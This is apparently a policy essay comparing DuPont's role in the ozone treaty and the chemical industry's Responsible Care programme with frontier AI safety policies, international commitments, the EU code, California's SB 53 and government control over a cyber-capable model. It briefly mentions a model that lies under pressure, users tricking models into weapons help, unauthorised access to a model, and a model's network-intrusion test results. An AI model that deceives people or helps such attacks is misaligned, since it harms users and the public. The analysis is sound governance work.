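### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont's chairman said the company had acted as soon as hard evidence appeared. His account partly fits the dates, since each announcement followed new scientific work. But science alone doesn't explain why DuPont wanted a treaty when it had promised to stop making CFCs on its own. Falkner also points out that the NASA findings were not conclusive and DuPont could have kept defending the existing limits, as most CFC users did.

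Maxwell and Briscoe think the real decision came in 1986 and that money explains much of it. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too many factories, and the inflation-adjusted price of CFCs had barely moved for more than a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill to make them. Customers would not pay that price while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. It also risked little, because CFCs made up only about 2% of its sales.

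Fear of American regulation better explains why DuPont wanted an international rule. EPA officials said that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere, and DuPont's environmental manager for CFCs thought strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. A treaty was likely to set a slower timetable and would also bind the Europeans, who had kept their aerosol sales the last time the United States acted first.

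Two other explanations are weaker. One is that DuPont gave up CFCs because its patents were running out, but Smith says those patents expired in the 1940s. The other is that DuPont feared lawsuits over skin cancer. Maxwell and Briscoe do not count this among DuPont's reasons, and a limit on future production would not have protected the company from claims over CFCs already in the air.

Whether substitutes were ready before the treaty is more disputed. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has written that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested this by counting US patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes and comparing them with those for industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. The number of patents on the substitutes stayed low and flat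 until 1987. She estimates the increase after the treaty at about 400% with her main method and 135% with an alternative. The increase was gradual, whereas companies hiding finished inventions should have filed a burst of patents as soon as the treaty made those inventions valuable.

Dugoua's result concerns the whole industry, so DuPont could still have had a head start. Falkner reports that the company spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and revived the programme in 1986, although Smith puts the earlier spending much lower, at $3 million to $4 million a year. DuPont most probably had no finished product in 1986 but had good reason to think it would win a race to develop one.

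When the chemical industry changed its position, governments also learned that it could develop substitutes within five years. This admission gave the EPA and environmental groups a much stronger case for a full phase-out.

### How the treaty dealt with outsiders

DuPont's support helped governments reach an agreement, but it gave no country a reason to join the treaty or stay in it. Without a penalty, a country outside the treaty could have attracted CFC factories and exported cheap refrigerators to members. The protocol therefore restricted members' trade with non-members in CFCs and products containing them. It also threatened a ban on goods made using CFCs, even if the goods contained none.

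A country that stayed out of the treaty would lose more customers and suppliers with each new member. The restrictions therefore met Barrett's requirement that a treaty also enforce participation. In the earlier example of two developers, a trade penalty of more than 1 would remove the rival's incentive to break the agreement.

Developing countries needed a different incentive. They wanted money and technology, arguing that richer countries had caused the problem by consuming more than 80% of CFCs. At a 1990 meeting in London, the richer countries agreed to a fund and promised easier access to technology. But they refused to make companies license their inventions, which protected DuPont's investment in substitutes.

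The London meeting also replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. Dugoua argues that the first, modest limits led companies to innovate, and that innovation made the next limits cheaper to accept. The electronics industry, for example, had called the solvent CFC-113 essential, and the chemical companies doubted they could replace it soon. AT&T and other electronics firms then found other ways to clean circuit boards, or to avoid cleaning them at all. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992. Supporting the treaty had not given DuPont control over what came next, and it lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

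### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body of the US industry, created the Responsible Care program in 1989. Five years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and polls showed that the public blamed the whole industry for such disasters. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. But members chose their own targets and graded their own progress, and a decade later the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

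King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined whether the programme reduced pollution. They studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxic Release Inventory, a US government register to which factories have to report their emissions. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large companies that owned about a third of the facilities.

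Large firms, well-known firms, and firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong. Members did not improve faster than non-members. They improved more slowly in the simpler statistical models, but the gap was no longer statistically significant in models that controlled for lasting differences between firms. Those models rely on firms that joined or left during the period, so they provide little evidence about the founding members.

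The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members cut theirs faster after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the firms outside it. If so, it spread good behaviour by putting more pressure on outsiders and less on members. A less generous reading is that poor performers joined because membership made them look like everyone else. The data are not enough to tell which reading is right, and they exclude accidents, which the codes may have reduced.

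The association later tightened the programme. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes an industry representative who said that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included third-party verification. Basta, in the trade press, called the programme's mandatory compliance and auditing remarkable. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King later wrote that effective programmes have clear, impartial evaluation and face pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. He also cites a government report that credits his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care to improve. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so they can't show whether the later outside checks lowered emissions.

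The American nuclear industry offers some evidence that outside enforcement matters. The scholar Joseph Rees studied the industry's self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave its assessments to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. But the nuclear industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry and less competition between them, so enforcement may not fully explain the institute's success.

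Responsible Care spread to other countries, but often in a weaker form. *Voluntary Codes* notes that many national chemical associations did not make it a condition of membership. A company code that works fairly well at home may therefore achieve less abroad, even under the same name.

### Four conditions, and how AI compares

DuPont's position helped the ozone treaty because the company could expect to sell a substitute, the rule also bound its competitors, others could check compliance, and countries that stayed out faced penalties. Few of these conditions held for Responsible Care, and only some hold for frontier AI.

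| Condition | Montreal Protocol | Early Responsible Care | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader has a substitute to sell | Yes, though still in development | No | Not for the most capable models |
| A rule binds its rivals | Yes, in all member countries | Only association members, with weak enforcement | Partly, mainly in the EU |
| Others can check compliance | Yes, mostly through production figures | Emissions yes, management practices hardly | Computing power partly, safety work hardly |
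| Outsiders pay a price | Yes, through trade restrictions | No formal penalty | Not under any global agreement |

The lack of a substitute is the most serious gap in the comparison. DuPont put 2% of its sales at risk, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI depend on their models for nearly all of theirs. A customer who wants the most capable model won't pay more for one developed more slowly. The ozone case is a better precedent for narrow shared safeguards than for pacing AI development. A company can block a model's help with biological weapons and lose little revenue, because it can still sell everything else the model does.

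A leading AI company that supports international limits should also expect the suspicion DuPont faced in Europe. Maxwell and Briscoe welcome coalitions of "the green and the greedy" and advise governments to look for companies that stand to gain from regulation. In the ozone case the profit motive did little harm, because cutting CFC production protected the ozone layer regardless of who profited. But an AI rule could benefit the leading company without lowering the risk, for example by requiring a licence that only the largest developers could afford. Governments would do better to examine the rule closely than to argue about the company's motives.

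CFCs were also easier to count. There were fewer than half a dozen major producers, and DuPont had helped build a reliable system for reporting production. In AI, governments can count chips and data centres, but the amount of hardware doesn't show how carefully a company uses it. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because American law made factories publish their emissions, and AI has no comparable record of safety work. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) finds a similar weakness in the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no formal verification and was violated. Concern about trade secrets, which AI companies also have in large numbers, helped block a proposal to add verification.

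Advanced chips are the obvious candidate for trade restrictions on countries that refuse to join an AI agreement, since computing power is hard to do without and few companies can make the best chips. But these restrictions would be easier to get around than those on CFCs, because a country that stayed out could still download an open-weight model, and China can make some chips of its own. Restrictions would work best against countries that need imported hardware and have no strong developer, but other countries' participation matters more.

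DuPont was the largest CFC producer throughout the thirteen years between the first ozone warning and the treaty. But the lead in AI changes so often that a government could plan a negotiation around one company's position and another company could be ahead before the talks began.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists clear scientific agreement among the conditions that made the ozone treaty possible, and notes that AI involves a wider range of actors and more immediate competition. Ozone loss also built up gradually, so governments could begin with a 50% cut and tighten it as they learned more. Beginning with modest limits on AI is riskier if a single accident could be catastrophic.

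*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) prefers the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as precedents because they combine legal obligations with technical inspection. Those treaties are probably the better guide to policing an AI agreement between military rivals. The ozone treaty is more useful for judging when a company's support is worth having. DuPont's support became valuable in 1986, when the company stopped asking governments to wait and backed a limit that would also bind its competitors.

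## How company safety policies enter agreements, and what happens when companies rewrite them

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety initiative, kept its name as it spread to other countries but often became weaker. Safety policies for advanced AI have also spread. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, its rivals followed, and such policies then became part of an international commitment, a European code and a Californian law. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to stop training and releasing models whenever its safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities. By then, the international commitment and the European code contained similar promises.

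### From one policy to sixteen promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy consisted of if-then rules. If a model gained a specific dangerous ability, such as helping a person with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL, after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The first version (Anthropic, 2023) covered only catastrophes that a model directly causes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. When Anthropic announced the policy, it said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work couldn't keep up.

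OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both used the same structure under different names. OpenAI calls its thresholds "High" and "Critical", and Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels".

Four days after Google DeepMind published its framework, sixteen companies accepted the commitments in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. According to Longterm Wiki, each signatory must define the point at which a risk becomes "intolerable" and must not develop or deploy a model that goes beyond it. With these commitments, companies from four regions of the world promised roughly what Anthropic alone had promised eight months earlier.

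The EU's Code of Practice followed in July 2025, with a chapter on safety and security for developers of the most capable models. In September 2025, California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

### What governments kept

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) puts extracts from twelve company policies next to the European and Californian rules. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was called ARC Evals until late 2023. The table uses those extracts and adds the Seoul commitments.

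| Text | Capability thresholds | Required safeguards | Promise to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy (2025) | Anthropic defines one or more for each danger | A matching ASL standard | No training or release without adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | High and Critical | Before release at High, during development at Critical | Development halts at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
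| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | Critical Capability Levels | Security and deployment measures | Work continues only if the company judges the risk acceptable |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Each company decides what is intolerable | Each company explains how it will stay below that point | No development or release if it can't |
| EU code (2025) | Measurable tiers, at least one of them not yet reached | Appropriate, and robust against attack | No development, sale or use unless the risk is acceptable |
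| SB 53 (2025) | The company describes its own | The company describes its own | None |

The idea of a threshold passed into the EU code almost unchanged. For biological weapons, Anthropic's policy covered models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education, and OpenAI's covered models that could give meaningful help to a "novice" with a basic relevant background. The code turns this into a general rule about tiers of capability, requiring at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, so that the developer always has a further danger to test for.

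The safeguards became less detailed as they moved from company policy into the EU code and SB 53. Anthropic's 2025 policy listed steps to take if the company couldn't meet the standard for a dangerous model, such as blocking some answers, substituting a weaker model or, in the worst case, deleting the model's trained parameters. The EU code calls for "appropriate" safeguards that hold up when users try to get around them, and SB 53 only requires companies to describe theirs. Some of this vagueness may be reasonable. Anthropic had replaced many of its own technical requirements with general standards in October 2024 so that it could adapt them as it learned more.

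The Seoul commitments and the EU's code of practice include the promise to stop, but California's SB 53 does not. Under SB 53, a developer must review whether its safeguards are adequate when it decides to deploy a model, but it may still deploy the model if they aren't. The law's definition of a catastrophe is stricter than the one Anthropic chose in 2023, because it sets a far lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

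At Seoul, 27 countries also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for AI help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, ended without any shared thresholds. The companies had given governments a workable structure for an agreement, but governments never agreed on the thresholds, so each company still decides for itself how much risk is too much.

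### Who prompted whom

In its explanation of the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own. The dates fit that description better for OpenAI than for Google DeepMind, which took eight months. Anthropic also says that the principles behind such policies helped to inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code.

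In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that inspired its approach. ARC Evals, now METR, published its own explanation, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a week after Anthropic's policy. It wanted such a policy to be a strong and reliable signal that a developer would notice when further scaling became too dangerous and would react appropriately.

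Before the Bletchley summit, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies and recommended a practice it called responsible capability scaling. In its reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed this, said it would like all leading developers to adopt such policies, and wrote that "this motivated" it to publish its own. It's unclear whether "this" means the government's advocacy or Anthropic's own wish to see such policies spread. Anthropic also said in the reply that it was adopting its policy unilaterally.

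Government deadlines explain much of the later spread of these policies. The Seoul signatories agreed to publish their policies by the Paris summit, and Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in the month of that summit. Those six make up half of the twelve policies that METR lists. OpenAI had announced the team behind its framework a few days before the Bletchley summit, and Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before Seoul. Governments were asking for such policies each time, so none of these cases passes the earlier test for a race to the top.

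The likeliest account is that ARC Evals designed the policy and Anthropic showed that a leading company would adopt one, after which governments set a date that got most of the others to publish. Anthropic's contribution was still important. British officials could ask other companies for something that already existed, which is easier than asking for something new. (Some critics object that a leading company also gains commercially when rules resemble its own practices.)

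### Who published and who followed through

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a policy on severe risks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two had published documents on different subjects, IBM on its general AI governance and Samsung on AI that runs on its devices.

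All three Chinese signatories are among the six. One of them, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), makes the open-weight model GLM-5.3. The commitment therefore had the least visible effect on the developers whose models are hardest to control after release. Chinese companies have made a parallel set of domestic promises, so those without a policy may still do safety work.

Some of the twelve policies omit commitments the companies made in Seoul. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. So only eight of the twenty signatories, or 40%, had included a condition for stopping development in their own policies, although all twenty had accepted one in Seoul.

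METR's count is also generous, because it includes any condition for halting, however loose. Google DeepMind gives examples of when it would consider a risk acceptable and continue. OpenAI's leadership can accept "residual risks" and makes the final decision on every release. xAI is willing to deploy a model that lies in just under half of cases on MASK, which tests whether models are honest under pressure. A signatory can satisfy the Seoul wording with a very weak threshold because nobody else has to approve the threshold.

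Researchers have scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted every best practice already present in the other policies would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies' choices rather than immature science.

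It is harder to tell whether companies follow their policies than whether they publish them, since outsiders rarely see how a company decides to release a model. An earlier promise gives some reason to doubt that they do. Four developers agreed at Bletchley to let government testers examine models before release, but three had not yet done so by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor, but said regulation would have to accompany them.

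### When a rival's conduct lowers the standard

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that its safeguards prevent less harm once a similar model is available without them. It must first confirm that the situation has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

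Anthropic's 2025 policy contained an exception similar to OpenAI's. Under it, Anthropic would also have had to press the US government for regulation. Google DeepMind can treat its protection against theft as adequate if it matches what others give similar models. ARC Evals (now METR) had recommended some such flexibility in 2023, because cautious companies might otherwise slow down while careless ones pressed ahead. But it wanted any company using the exception to say openly that its scaling was no longer safe.

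In the earlier weakest-link example, where only the lower of two efforts counts, a leader facing a careless rival could gain by dropping to the rival's level. OpenAI's clause allows OpenAI to drop most of the way to that level. If every developer had the same clause and none broke its own rules first, nobody could use it. But a single developer without strict safeguards is enough to let all the others use it, and several of the Seoul signatories had not published a policy.

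This makes participation by weaker developers more important to an agreement between governments. A developer that stays outside adds its own risk and may also give the members a reason to relax. OpenAI's conditions limit the damage, particularly the duty to announce a change, which would at least give governments a warning. However, for most of the conditions, OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

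### Anthropic stops promising to act alone

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed the company "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do in any case from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that the industry provide a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following its industry recommendations unilaterally.

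Anthropic's main reason, as the race models would predict, is that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protection set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

In its accompanying explanation, Anthropic also said that the policy had not produced the evidence it had hoped for. The company had expected that a model crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act together, but its tests gave ambiguous results. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for biological and chemical weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low, although it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials didn't settle the matter, partly because more powerful models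 were available by the time the trials finished. A government with doubts about regulation could reasonably decide to wait after seeing the same results.

The other difficulty was that the next set of safeguards might be impossible for any single company to implement. Anthropic cites RAND, an American research organisation, which says that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have written easier requirements and claimed to meet them, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

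Some conditional promises remain in an appendix and apply mostly to "highly capable" models. The latest version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), defines these roughly as models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. If effective computing power normally grew ninefold in a year, at double the pace it would grow about 81-fold.

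If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same argument, it will match their level of safety, delaying its own work if necessary. If a single competitor finds a better safeguard, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it but does not promise to delay.

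These conditions will seldom hold. The lead in capability changes so often that Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence that nobody was close behind. The promise to match careful competitors lapses if even one competitor is careless, or if Anthropic can't tell whether one is. It also gives each rival little reason to cooperate, since a rival that is careful gets nothing unless all the others are careful too.

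Anthropic changed the policy four more times by July. In April it clarified that it might also pause when none of the conditions applied, and the July version says the company "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. According to METR's *Published company policies*, the July version was still the latest in November.

### What the policies were for

Holden Karnofsky worked with ARC Evals on the original idea for these policies in 2023, then joined Anthropic and led the drafting of version 3.0 of its policy. He says the policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, give legislators tested practices to draw on and build agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause was never a main goal. He thinks the approach worked for Anthropic's defences against misuse. Many parts of the company had to cooperate to stop users from tricking its models into helping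 with chemical and biological weapons, and he credits a public goal backed by senior managers with getting them to do it.

Karnofsky says the harder promises did some damage. Anthropic knew that if it declared a model to be over one of the highest thresholds, it would have to pause alone. He describes enormous pressure to find that models were still below those thresholds, though he doesn't believe the company made unreasonable judgements. This is a serious argument against agreements that automatically penalize a developer for bad results on its own tests, but a weaker one against penalties that depend on somebody else's tests.

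He also argues that the leader in a race is in the best position to offer a draw, so a company that stops and falls behind may have less influence on a later agreement. Hoel's work on climate negotiations suggests the same. Karnofsky doubts that any leading company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this. Companies' pauses later in 2026 tested that forecast.

Karnofsky's account of the policy's original purpose fits ARC Evals' advice on flexibility, but fits Anthropic's own public statements less well. In its reply to the British government, Anthropic called the commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment perhaps the policy's most notable feature, so governments that took the promise at face value had not misread it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

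Critics reply that nothing binding remains. Outside evaluators can warn Anthropic about a model but can't prevent its release, and describing the safeguards the industry needs is different from adopting them. Critics expect Anthropic to abandon any safeguard that would delay a model by months. Defenders answer that public risk assessments and experienced evaluators make later legislation easier.

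The critics are right about stopping, but the new policy does impose other firm duties. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and share the unredacted version with at least 200 employees. For "highly capable" models, it must admit outside reviewers and ask them to publish their findings. It also commissions a yearly check of whether it followed its own procedures. These duties give governments information about danger but don't require the company to act on it. Anthropic's board can change them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission.

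Karnofsky acknowledges that regulators could conclude from the change either that company promises were empty or that companies can't keep the risks low without regulation. He thinks there is truth in both. Anthropic itself draws the second conclusion, which is more useful for an international agreement. In version 3.0, it says that outside bodies should judge the safety arguments of all leading developers and that countries should harmonise their rules.

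### What Anthropic had already signed

The promise Anthropic dropped closely resembles one it had made in Seoul. There it agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below its own thresholds, with no exception for a developer whose rivals are less careful. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may go ahead with such a model if it believes the benefits to the world justify the risk.

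In Anthropic's defence, each signatory sets its own thresholds, and the Seoul text allows a company to change its approach as the science develops if it explains the change publicly, which Anthropic did at length. Anthropic also says it hasn't yet faced the situation it was preparing for, in which keeping the old promise would mean falling behind less careful rivals. On a strict reading, it has therefore not deployed an intolerably dangerous model in breach of the commitment. But it has withdrawn its assurance that it would never do so, which was most of what the commitment offered other governments.

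No government can enforce the Seoul commitments, so their value depended on what the signatories wrote in their own policies. The wording of the EU code, by contrast, stays the same when a company revises its policy. Anthropic signed the code in 2025, and Measure 4.2 still requires signatories to hold back a model unless its risks are acceptable. The signatory makes that judgement first, but the European Commission can question it. The critics are therefore wrong if they mean that Anthropic no longer has any obligation to hold back a model.

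SB 53 falls somewhere in between. It requires a developer to comply with its published framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But the developer may also rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law can punish a company for ignoring its policy but can't stop it from weakening the policy first. (Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate compliance document, so version 3.0 didn't automatically change what it owes California.)

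An agreement that relies on company policies can lose much of its content when a company rewrites them, without any government voting to change it. It is safer to write the duty itself into the agreement, but thresholds go out of date. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic redefined its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The old definition covered models that could significantly help expert teams cause damage far worse than COVID-19. The new one is harder to meet in one way, because a model has to be able to replace scarce world-class specialists, and easier in another, because the damage only has to be comparable to COVID-19. A treaty that had fixed the old wording would have needed an amendment. Governments could instead write the duty to stop into the treaty and let an independent body update the thresholds.

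### Refusing the European code

Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign the EU code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Later that month xAI said it would sign only the chapter on safety and security, because it considered other parts, especially those on copyright, harmful to innovation.

Neither decision led to a general retreat. After Meta refused to sign the code, Google announced that it would sign despite its own concerns, and the Commission's list of signatories in August also included Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta gained little by refusing, because the AI Act applies to it anyway. It has to show compliance in some other way and can expect more questions from the Commission. The ozone treaty put pressure on outsiders by restricting trade with them, and the AI Act puts similar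 but milder pressure on companies that want to sell in Europe.

Meta's refusal weakened the code as a common standard. Regulators can compare signatories' documents under the same headings, but Meta may organise its evidence differently. Its public criticism also gave other opponents of the code a prominent ally. xAI's partial signature harmed safety less, because the chapter it accepted includes the thresholds, the safeguards and the duty to hold back a dangerous model. xAI's decision also showed that a company may accept safety rules while rejecting copyright rules, which is a reason to keep the two separate in a future agreement.

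Governments will learn little about how safely a company works by checking whether it signed the code. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a few months after it had dropped its promise. Meta, which had refused to sign the code, rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI, which had signed the safety chapter, fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade. Mistral, which had signed the whole code, came last. The institute campaigns for stricter AI regulation. Its reviewers also grade much more than compliance with the code, so these results don't show that any company broke it.

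## Control over who may use a model as a source of leverage

A company that builds a model has leverage because others need its permission to use the model, whereas anyone can copy its published safety policy. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems and gave it to about fifty organisations. Over the next months, banks, regulators and the European Commission asked for access too. In June the US government cut off all foreign users of the model's successors in a single evening, which showed that the government held part of this leverage.

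Governments have practical reasons to want early access to a model that can find software flaws. They learn what attackers may soon be able to do, since rival developers usually catch up within months. Their banks and power companies can find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers exploit them. Officials can also test the model themselves instead of relying on the developer's description of it.

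### Who received Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. In the system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic wrote that it had decided not to make the model generally available because of the large increase in capabilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction.

Instead, it supplied the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, all American: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to pay for their use.

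By Anthropic's own count, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company says the slow part is now checking, reporting and fixing them.

The US National Security Agency was using Claude Mythos Preview by late April. Britain's AI Security Institute also had access to the model and published its findings in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The tests included capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a target and retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

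The institute had also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture completely, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6.

The simulated network had no defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them, but couldn't say how it would do against well-defended ones. The model also failed a second simulation involving industrial equipment. An independent test with limits like these is more useful to other governments than Anthropic's own announcement. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that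 a newer version of Mythos soon cleared all of the institute's simulations.

### Who had to wait

Within ten days of the announcement, the Indian payment companies Razorpay, Pine Labs and One97, which owns Paytm, were asking for access to Mythos to look for flaws in their own systems (Bloomberg, *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos*, 2026). Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, objected that a model held by a few big American companies would distort competition (Bloomberg, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026).

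Nagel's colleague Michael Theurer wanted European governments to ask Anthropic, "or rather the United States", officially for access to Mythos (The Star, *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*, 2026). He had reason to name the United States, because that same week the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to give about 70 more organisations access, for a total of about 120. An unnamed official said the government feared misuse and worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's own work (The Next Web, *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

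The fear of misuse had some basis. On the day of the announcement, a small group from a private online forum gained unauthorised access to the model, and every additional partner gives intruders another way in. But the objection only delayed the expansion. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, after what it described as several weeks of collaboration with its partners and the US government.

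Japan was among those countries. On 12 May its three largest banks had taken their request to Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who was visiting Tokyo, and the American side signalled that it would consider the request favourably. Jiji Press reported the meeting in *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. Three weeks later the Japanese government and several financial institutions had access, according to *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*. Nothing published shows that Bessent arranged this access, but the banks evidently thought an American minister could help them obtain a private company's product.

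The European Union waited longest for access. Schaefer (2026) reports in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that by 11 May the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without getting it. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic might want only the best outside testers, to limit leaks and bureaucracy. Britain's institute had a track record, which the EU's AI Office lacked. Choosing testers this way is sensible for a company, but it favours governments that already have experience, and an agency can hardly gain experience of testing advanced models without access to them.

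At the end of May, Anthropic offered access to its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which would be the first EU body to have it (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)). ENISA didn't begin testing until September, though Anthropic was not responsible for all of the delay. The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, and within two weeks the US government had intervened.

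### How Washington cut off foreign users

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that block most cybersecurity requests. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a few Glasswing partners. A week earlier Anthropic had written that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that did.

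On 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model inside or outside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

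Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's export bureau privately tell a single company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers he cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A separate regulation covers goods and technology that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

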